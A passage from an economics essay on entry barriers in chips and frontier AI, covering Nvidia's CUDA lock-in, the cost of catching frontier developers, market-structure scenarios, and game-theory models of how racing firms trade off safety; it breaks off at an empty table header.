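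These losses came long after Intel had dropped the disputed contracts, so ending the contracts was not enough by itself to cause them. Intel's manufacturing delays gave AMD an opportunity. AMD had also given up its own factories in 2009, and TSMC now makes its most advanced processors. A customer worried about supply now has to consider whether AMD can get enough of TSMC's output, rather than whether it can afford to build a factory. The need to build factories had made Intel's contracts more effective, and the growth of foundries lowered that barrier.

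A second supplier also gives buyers an alternative when the leader is delayed, a benefit the model hardly captures. In the simulated monopoly, research succeeds or fails independently each quarter, so the chance of three years without any improvement is less than 1 in 100,000. Intel's 10nm process, however, was about three years late. Intel kept improving the processors it made on its older process, but buyers who wanted something better could turn to AMD. If AMD had disappeared in the 2000s, those buyers would have had to wait or move away from x86.

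Some companies have moved away from x86 anyway. Apple and Qualcomm make PC processors with the rival Arm instruction set, and Amazon and Nvidia make Arm processors for data centres. Contracts with PC makers could not keep all of these processors out of the market, and a company that designs processors for its own use does not need to sell to Intel's customers.

### Why software makes it hard to leave Nvidia

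Nvidia holds a similar position in the market for processors that train and run AI models. It began by making graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images by doing thousands of simple calculations at once. AI models need the same kind of calculation. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a software platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics.

CUDA includes an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the GPU, and large libraries of ready-made routines. A GPU is fast only if a program divides the work well and keeps data close to where the calculations happen, and Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning the routines to do this on each new GPU. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code and instead use general tools such as PyTorch, which call Nvidia's routines.

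CUDA officially runs only on Nvidia's hardware. AMD has its own platform, with tools that convert much CUDA code automatically, and Google's chips use another. But a converted program may run slowly until somebody tunes it for the new chip, and a company that switches has to test that the program still gives the right results. Engineers who know CUDA also have to learn the new platform, and while they do, chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each may sit partly idle. As CUDA gains users, other developers have more reason to write for it, which attracts more users. Lieberman and Montgomery added this network effect to their list of first-mover advantages.

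CUDA is harder to classify as a barrier than Intel's payments to PC makers, because it is useful to customers and Nvidia had to pay to develop it. Rivals have to pay to develop software too, so that cost is not a barrier under Stigler's definition. But rivals must also persuade customers to rewrite programs that already work, which Nvidia had to do much less when few such programs existed.

The cost of switching depends mainly on how much software a company has, while the saving depends on how many chips it buys. Suppose rewriting and maintaining the software costs $50 million a year, and a rival's chips are 20% cheaper for the same work. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips would save $20 million and should stay with Nvidia. One that spends $5 billion would save $1 billion and should switch. The break-even point is $250 million a year in chip spending. We should therefore expect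 Nvidia to lose its largest customers first, who can also afford to design their own chips.

### How much of the market rivals had taken by late 2026

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips are counted. *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* (郑, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Futurum that Nvidia has 95% of the market for data-centre GPUs and AMD about 4.5%. The estimate leaves out chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at about three-fifths.

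Together, the two figures suggest that specialised chips have taken far more from Nvidia than AMD has. If Nvidia's 60% of computing power is 95% of what GPUs supply, GPUs account for about 63% of the total and other chips for about 37%. AMD's share would be only about 3%. The calculation is rough because the two estimates may not measure the market in the same way, but the gap is large enough to support the comparison.

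Google has gone furthest in selling such chips to others. It first designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own use, but in November 2026 it said that nearly 100 customers were using them, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Anthropic is one of them. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, expects 10 gigawatts of one TPU generation to go into service in 2026. Amazon also works with Broadcom on its own chips. Microsoft announced a new AI chip in October and plans to install several gigawatts of the series from 2027.

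AMD competes more directly by selling GPUs to anyone who wants them. In the second half of 2026 it began shipping Helios, its first complete rack of AI processors, to customers including Meta, OpenAI and Oracle. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, has said revenue from its AI GPUs could pass $30 billion in 2027. AMD's current share is so small that AMD could grow very fast without hurting Nvidia much.

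In June 2026, Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported that Nvidia's dominance was extending further into inference, the running of finished models. Some observers had expected its software to matter less for inference than for training, because a company that runs the same model billions of times can justify tuning it for another chip. Nvidia also argues that chips designed around one kind of model are a gamble. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, pointed out that a chip built for a single model fixes the method in silicon, whereas programmers can keep finding faster ways to use a GPU.

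Nvidia's position looked less secure after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Its shares fell 11% in four days, while AMD's rose 30%. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argued in Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) that the change was risky because large customers were already developing rival chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals had begun to win customers before Huang left. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and CUDA works as well as it did before the resignation.

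Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive, had already described how Nvidia might respond to losing its largest customers. In August she told investors that many buyers outside the big cloud companies, such as governments and smaller cloud providers, had no interest in designing chips. These buyers face the highest switching costs relative to what they could save. But they can now leave Nvidia without designing chips, by renting or buying them from Google or AMD. Google's customers already include universities and retailers, though it is unclear from this how much of their work they have moved.

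## Whether the leaders in frontier AI can be caught

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, buy or rent huge numbers of Nvidia's and Google's chips. They are also racing one another, and a common argument is that only a few can stay in the race. It depends on four claims:

- Reaching the frontier costs more each year.
- A follower has to pay about as much as the leader did.
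- A lead feeds itself, because it brings in revenue, user data, computing capacity and AI that speeds up AI research.
- Customers rarely switch.

If all four are true, the market resembles the one with room for only one chip factory, except that the factory gets more expensive every year. If followers can catch up cheaply or customers can switch easily, heavy spending at the frontier won't necessarily keep competitors out.

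### What it costs to reach the frontier

Spending on computing has grown extremely fast. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

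Much of this money goes to the companies that own the data centres. The supercomputing researcher Satoshi Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts Meta's planned 2026 capital spending alone at $125 billion to $145 billion. An AI developer that rents from such companies avoids the up-front cost of building, though it may have to sign a long contract.

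Only some of a developer's costs are entry costs. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs from near-final projections that The Information reported.

| Anthropic's costs in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4.1 |
| Computing to run models for customers | 2.7 |
| Staff and everything else | 2.9 |
| Total | 9.7 |

A newcomer with no customers does not yet pay the $2.7 billion. That leaves up to $7 billion a year, and most of it is sunk, because a developer that gives up cannot recover what it spent on salaries and experiments.

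The training run that produces a finished model accounts for surprisingly little of this. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

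At the rent Anthropic pays for one data centre, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $600 million, or 6% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Anthropic rents the data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's company xAI for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka. Colossus 1 has more than 200,000 AI chips. If each chip carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, the data centre needs about two weeks to reach that total.

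"Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter in the LessWrong thread guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and forecasts $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. The forecast, made in July before Anthropic's disclosure, assumes that the computing used in a run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, or 39-fold over four years, while each operation gets 10% to 25% cheaper a year. If better algorithms can replace extra computing as much as Kaplan describes, the cost of a run could rise much more slowly.

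A steep rise in costs need not reduce the number of firms if the market grows as fast. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that buyers spent $3 billion on generative AI in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the market was approaching $200 billion a year by August 2026. The market had therefore grown about 65-fold, while Anthropic's yearly computing bill had grown about 90-fold.

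Research spending at the frontier is an endogenous sunk cost, because developers raise it to outdo one another. If the cost of entry had risen as fast as Anthropic's computing bill, the square-root formula used earlier for chipmakers would predict only about 15% fewer firms. The actual cost of entry has probably risen less, because that bill also covers running models for customers. The first claim is therefore true in dollars, but the market has so far grown nearly as fast as the cost of entry.

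### Whether followers pay as much

A follower can avoid much of what the leader spent. One method is distillation, in which the follower sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower can then buy the solution to a hard problem without paying for the thousands of attempts the leader's model may have needed to learn it.

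Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs about 40 times as much as matching the previous frontier by distillation and further training of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), so the follower spends about 2.5% of what the leader does. The imitators in Edwin Mansfield's study paid about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, but they were copying a current product rather than the previous generation. Matsuoka forecasts that the follower's cost will fall towards $5 million by 2030.

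Better algorithms also lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to algorithms, not just to added computing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some of those gains come after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers to problems in areas such as science or programming. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the model can compress text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. A follower could make similar improvements to a good open-weight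 model without repeating pretraining.

A follower has to know how to build a frontier model, and that depends on what leaders publish. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its early models on it. Korinek and Vipra write that the rapid rise of language models then caught Google by surprise.

Developers now guard their methods more closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation group, had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their data. If he is right, a competitor with the same budget would get a worse model. Know-how can keep out even a well-funded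 follower, as with EUV machines.

Distillation is also limited to models that followers can query. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available but restricted access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The evidence therefore contradicts the second claim for a follower that only wants to match last year's models. It is a much weaker guide to the cost of catching up with the leader, since a company that wants to overtake the leader has nobody to copy for the final step.

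### How far behind the open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored about where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Matsuoka judges that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, already matched or exceeded the leading closed models in June on tests of long programming tasks, which would mean there was no lag.

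The two measures cover different skills, and a developer can catch up in programming before it catches up in cybersecurity. Developers can also train for well-known tests, which makes a model look better than it is in ordinary use. Zero lag on a few programming tests is therefore weak evidence that the open-weight models have caught up in general.

Both measures also compare only released models. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the leading developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a competitor six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the real one. This may not matter to customers, who cannot buy the internal model, but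 it matters for research because the leader's own staff can use it.

Followers have closed larger gaps before. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's release, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original version, and several were free to download. OpenAI had improved its own models in the meantime, so most of the 16 still trailed its latest ones.

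### Whether a lead feeds itself

In a feedback loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing, and the computing produces better AI. If the loop were strong enough, the firm with the most revenue would keep its lead.

OpenAI once had the most revenue, but Anthropic has overtaken it. OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end, and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI also had far more users in 2024, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first. If user data were decisive, that lead should have helped OpenAI stay ahead.

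The loop may still protect the leaders as a group. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion by August 2026, more than half of the estimated market. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold. Spending is not the same as computing power, but if these trends continued, the two companies would probably take a growing share of the world's AI computing power, and a third company could find it hard to get enough.

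The history of xAI fits this worry. Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. But by mid-2026, xAI had leased the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Meta was setting up a business to resell computing. Matsuoka calls both of them "former AI labs". A company would presumably have kept those chips if it expected to earn more by training its own models on them.

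Owning older chips brings a separate advantage. Matsuoka measures the cost of running models in dollars per petabyte of data read from a chip's memory, because memory reads limit how fast most models can produce text. In 2026, a company that had already paid for its chips could run them for about 5.4 cents per petabyte. A company buying new chips needed about 17.4 cents to cover its costs, partly because memory had become expensive. At a price of 10 cents, the established owner makes money on each petabyte and the newcomer never recovers its investment. Chips bought early can therefore deter entrants much as capacity built for that purpose would.

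Matsuoka forecasts that the newcomer's cost disadvantage will narrow from 3.2 times in 2026 to about 1.9 times in 2027, then widen to three or four times by 2030 as more of today's chips are paid off. But the cost advantage belongs to chip owners, who may not develop models. A new developer can rent old chips instead of buying new ones, as Anthropic did from xAI, but it then depends on how hard the owners compete for its business.

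### When AI speeds up AI research

A leading developer can also use its own models to improve the next ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That figure values usage at the prices customers pay, so it measures how much the researchers use the agents, not how good the results are.

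According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

Completing tasks faster speeds up research by less than one might expect, because experiments also need computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to

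labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers get done and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. Researchers would have to get three and a half times as much done for progress to double. A July note by METR (2026) suggests the same threshold and cites Anthropic's statement that the overall speed-up at the time of its Mythos model was "well short of" twofold.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed since then. METR's November assessment attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and that the extra computing then accounts for much of the gain.

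In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the acceleration. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Agents could not yet help much with research in 2024, so Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later, which would mean it was a follower catching up. Outsiders can't settle the question while most of METR's evidence remains confidential.

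When a leader gains tools that speed up its research, the effect on the race depends on when followers get similar tools. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it gains tools that speed up its research by 46%, and the follower gains equally good tools six months later. In those six months, the leader makes progress that would have taken nearly nine months at the old pace. The follower, now also working at the new pace, needs six months to cover the same ground. It is still six months behind in time, but its models are further behind in ability than before.

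The lag grows only if the follower cannot match the tools the leader had six months earlier. This could happen if the leader keeps its best models for internal use and the follower lacks the computing power to build its own. A follower with more computing power can compensate for weaker tools. By Tadepalli's formula, 2.3 times as much computing power makes up for researchers who get half as much done.

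AI-assisted research is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a large one, but in the period the published evidence covers, it had not stopped Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI. Both companies now have AI research tools, so any lasting advantage may be over firms outside the leading group.

### Prices and switching

In late 2024, the leading models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra report that when people judged the models' answers directly, rather than scoring them on fixed tests, OpenAI's best model beat Google's 55% of the time and Anthropic's fourth-ranked model 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

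Anthropic, at least, has charged well above the cost of running its models. Epoch AI estimates that running them took $2.7 billion of the company's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, which left a margin of 40% before research and staff. Customers were willing to pay those prices, so they evidently did not consider the cheapest model good enough for everything.

Matsuoka puts the price of GLM-5.2 at about a sixth of that of comparable closed models. Suppose a company pays $6 million a year for a closed model and could do the same work with an open-weight one for $1 million. It would save money by switching if testing the new model, adapting its software and correcting extra mistakes cost less than $5 million a year. A company that summarizes routine documents might easily save money this way, but one that uses AI to write software for hospitals might not, because a single serious error could cost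 more than the saving.

Matsuoka therefore expects the market to split into expensive models for demanding work and cheap ones for everything else. The main uncertainty is whether the price of the expensive ones will hold. If companies learn to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it, the cheap models may push all prices down.

Software that makes it easier to switch between AI developers already exists. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes programs that connect a company's applications to several developers' models, so the company can change supplier or divide its work among them. Switching remains difficult for a company that has built a product around one model's special features or has trained a developer's model further on its own data.

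Anthropic's rise suggests that customers were not tied to OpenAI, but it does not show how many switched. OpenAI's revenue tripled over the same year, so Anthropic could have overtaken it by winning new customers or by selling to companies that also bought from OpenAI. Total revenue does not separate these cases from switching, which makes the fourth claim the hardest of the four to test.

Besanson also considers what happens when a developer sells access to its model and competes with the companies that buy it. Anthropic, for example, sells a programming agent called Claude Code, and other companies sell agents that run on Anthropic's models. The developer could give those companies slower service or keep its best model for its own product. If this brought its own product an extra 15 a year from customers who left a rival, and lost it 10 in fees, the developer would gain. If the rival could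 easily move to another developer and take 20 in fees with it, the developer would lose. In the model, the incentive therefore weakens as switching gets easier. Besanson's calculations illustrate when such treatment would be profitable and are not evidence that any developer has done it.

### Concentration or a commodity market

Korinek and Vipra first point to economies of scale and scope as reasons to expect concentration. A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell its use to any number of customers, so with ten times as many customers, the training cost per customer is a tenth as much. The same model can also write code, translate and answer legal questions, which gives a general developer an advantage over a firm that would have to train a model for each task. Computing, data and skilled researchers are expensive, and a few companies hold much of each. Korinek and Vipra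 focus on the dangers that the market could tip towards one developer and that companies that own several stages of production could use one to protect another.

The paper presents this as a tendency and openly acknowledges the rivalry in 2024. The 2023 draft had to be revised because it described a market in which OpenAI held most of the sales. All four top-ranked developers had released or updated their best model within the previous three months.

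Price competition between AI developers is weaker evidence against concentration than it looks, because prices close to running cost can leave room for only one firm, as with the two chipmakers that undercut each other. Korinek and Vipra compare AI pricing in 2024 to this kind of competition. Several developers could sell at such prices only while investors covered their research costs in the hope of large profits later. If investors stop covering those costs, or if one developer gets far enough ahead to charge more, the number of developers could fall quickly.

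According to a view set out in economist Brad DeLong's newsletter, language models will become commodities, useful in many small ways but hard to charge much for. On this view, Chinese developers of open models seem to have accepted that outcome already, while Western ones depend on investors willing to keep losing money. The low prices of open-weight models support this view. The two leaders' revenue, which rose three and a half times in the first eight months of 2026, counts against it for now. But a boom can hide falling prices, because revenue keeps rising as long as use grows faster than prices fall.

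The commodity view also does not explain who would pay for the next frontier model. If every new model loses its price advantage within six months, its developer has at most six months to recover the cost of building it. Distillation is cheap only because someone else has paid for the original model, so followers who make the leader unprofitable may have less to copy.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

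*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) shows that concentration and commodity pricing are not simple opposites. It sets out four scenarios based on two separate questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| | Models become interchangeable | Models stay different |
|---|---|---|
| Little capital needed | *Generic AI*: more companies reach the frontier, and value moves to applications | *Specialized Frontiers*: companies with their own data keep leads in particular fields |
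| A lot of capital needed | *Brent Crude AI*: a few very large companies sell nearly identical output | *Big AI*: each generation needs more computing, data and capital, and a few leaders keep the profits |

Gahntz does not claim to know which of the four scenarios will happen. He argues that only *Big AI* would justify the very high valuations of frontier developers, and that every scenario carries a risk of concentration, though in different parts of the industry. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four, so antitrust authorities that watched only the model developers could miss the more concentrated market.

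The evidence from 2026 on capital barriers is mixed. Research budgets of several billion dollars a year suggest they are high, while training runs under 10²⁶ operations and cheap distillation suggest they are low. Capital may be a high barrier to leading but a low one to following six months behind, in which case the premium and mass markets could end up in different scenarios.

*Brent Crude AI* could also be unstable, since several firms selling identical output might undercut one another until none could recover its investment. Oil companies avoid this partly because none of them can quickly produce enough for the whole market. A shortage of chips and memory similarly limits AI developers, who cannot take all of a rival's customers without spare computing to serve them. The scenario would be harder to sustain once computing became plentiful.

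Matsuoka goes further than Gahntz by giving probabilities. He gives a 25% chance each to a crash caused by cheap, interchangeable models and to an oligopoly of companies that rent out older computing capacity, and divides the remaining 50% among three other outcomes. These are one researcher's judgements, and the nearly equal odds mainly reflect his uncertainty.

### Measuring whether the market is closing

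Market shares alone would not show whether the leaders in frontier AI can be caught, because Anthropic and OpenAI could hold the same combined share whether they were protected from newcomers or about to lose half their customers. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard with six kinds of measure: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Aoki, an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission, would weight them differently for different technologies and at different times.

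For frontier AI, the measures currently conflict. Anthropic's move past OpenAI is strong evidence of mobility, and the pace of new releases suggests rapid innovation. Access to inputs looks much worse. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Whether regulators see the market as competitive or closing would depend on whether they gave most weight to mobility or to inputs. The dashboard shows that they have to make this choice, but it can't determine which weighting is right.

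### Who would survive a bust

The leaders' position may depend on whether investors keep paying for expansion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's building plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing capacity. But Anthropic is one of the industry's fastest-growing companies, and a newcomer might not be able to borrow on similar terms.

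Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that if the money did run out, the bust could strengthen the dominant AI firms rather than ruin the biggest spenders and open the market. He compares AI to the American railroads and argues that these firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first.

The railroads consolidated after a financial panic in 1873. About three decades later, seven groups of financiers controlled two-thirds of American track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Slumps also reduced the number of memory-chip makers. The largest cloud companies are well placed to benefit from a similar consolidation in AI because they have profits from other businesses. The AI Now Institute argues that those profits let them bear short-term losses on AI and still gain most in the long run.

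The comparison with railroads has limits. Size would not protect a company that had borrowed heavily to buy chips at the highest prices, and Matsuoka forecasts that capacity due in 2028 and 2029 would lose the most if cheap models drag prices down. AI chips also lose their value much faster than railroad lines, which could stay useful for decades and were often the only ones in their area. A new developer could rent the chips cheaply from a bankrupt owner's creditors.

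Open-weight models would also survive a bust, and Princeton CITP suggests that other companies could build on them. Anyone with a copy of a model could keep running and improving it after its developer failed. But a company that wanted to train a better model from scratch would still need computing power, and might have to rent it from whichever cloud companies were left.

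## What a prize for being first does to caution

Firms that race to be first may spend more than they would like and, if the technology is dangerous, may also take more risk. Testing takes time, so a firm that tests thoroughly while its rivals do not may lose the race. As a result, every firm can end up testing less than it would choose if all of them had to test equally.

### How safety depends on the number of teams and what they know

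*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

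The team that succeeds gets 1, and each losing team gets 1 − *e*. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it can also stand for the part of the prize that a loser misses.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one of *n* teams slightly lowers its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if this value is 1 or more. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so expects to lose less from the extra risk.

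The table gives the chance of a disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When abilities are public, the strongest team's lead limits how careful it can be. If it is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1, any safety level above 0.3 would let the second team win by being more reckless.

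Adding teams can also lower the risk. If *μ* is 10, so that skipping precautions helps much less, and teams know only their own ability, the chance of a disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

### If being first is worth less

The right-hand half of the table shows what happens when a loser misses only half the prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the same point without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that a company gives up most by developing carefully when being first is very valuable. They acknowledged that later entrants often do better, and that companies are less likely to compete by cutting safety if the first-mover advantage is weak or absent. The evidence on frontier AI is mixed, since followers have matched older models cheaply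 but may find it much harder to overtake the leader.

AI development may also have no finish line. Askell and colleagues note that companies would then still hurry to stay ahead, especially if the gaps between them were small, but that a company with a long lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed. Market pressure may not correct this, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

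Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when all of them cooperate, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting the others' restraint, and all lose heavily when nobody cooperates. But in a more recent model, heavy shared losses may not be enough.

### When two firms would stop

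At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said he thought he would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

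In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A disaster can end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

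A firm that continues for another moment raises its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. It should stop when the percentage gain per year is no larger than the yearly risk of disaster. The gain depends on the rival's technology, so there are two limits on how far the race can go.

The lower limit, which Fudenberg and Koh call the monopolist's stopping point, is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from advancing, so the last firm still going has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

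The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at the level the two had just reached. While the rival is still advancing, this assumption is wrong and makes continuing look more attractive than it is. Even a firm that made this mistake would stop at the upper limit. If either firm stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to go on. Each firm therefore stops, since it can end the race by doing so.

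One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses Cournot competition. The price is 5 minus the firms' total output. Each unit costs 1 to make at the start, and development cuts that cost continuously, to 0.37 after a year. The risk of disaster is constant, and the chance of surviving a full year of development is 61%. The monopolist would stop after 0.51 years, when the unit cost is 0.60. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both firms continue to the upper limit of 0.59 years, when the unit cost is 0.56.

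The next table compares the expected profits of firms A and B, scaled so that each firm earns 100 if both stop immediately. It assumes the firms are very patient, so their earnings during the race hardly matter.

| | Chance of disaster | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at the start | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| A stops at the start and B continues alone | 22.5% | 63 | 112 |
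| Both continue to the upper limit | 25.5% | 92 | 92 |

Both firms would be better off if neither developed the technology further. But if A stops, B gains by continuing, and A loses more than it would have by racing. This happens because each firm counts the gain from its own lower costs and ignores the damage to its rival.

The race adds only three percentage points to the risk that a lone developer would take, so in this example the profit from progress causes most of the danger. The race adds more risk when profits depend more on being ahead. In another of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its technology. If the firms always split the prize equally, both limits are 1.0 years, and the chance of disaster by then is 22%. If a one-year lead gives a firm 73% of the prize, the limits are 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and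 78%. This supports Askell and colleagues' point that the size of the first-mover advantage matters.

These results also depend on the danger ending when development stops. If it persisted, a firm that stopped would still be exposed, so only the *additional* risk from further progress would give it a reason to stop. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher background risk could even prolong the race, because firms would have less to lose.

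### If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In their example, the risk of disaster is high, and disaster would come after one year on average if the firms kept going. A firm's profit grows by 50% a year with its own progress and falls by 25% a year with its rival's, both with continuous compounding, and the interest rate is 10%.

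If both firms stop immediately, each gets 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race until the disaster, each gets 1.18 times. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the firm that stopped gets only 0.74 times. When a rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does best to race as well, so racing until the disaster is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping immediately remains an equilibrium.

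The threshold delay is as long as 15 years, even though disaster is a year away, because racing is so bad for both firms in this example. With shorter delays, the race always ends before long, but each firm would like the other to stop first, since the one that stops second has slightly better technology, so the firms may go past the upper limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

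### If firms doubt each other's rationality

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Now suppose a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. The table shows what four plans are worth to a rational firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit. The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops at the start.

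| Average delay in noticing a stop | Stop at the start too | Keep going until sure the rival has stopped | Stop first, hoping the rival follows | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
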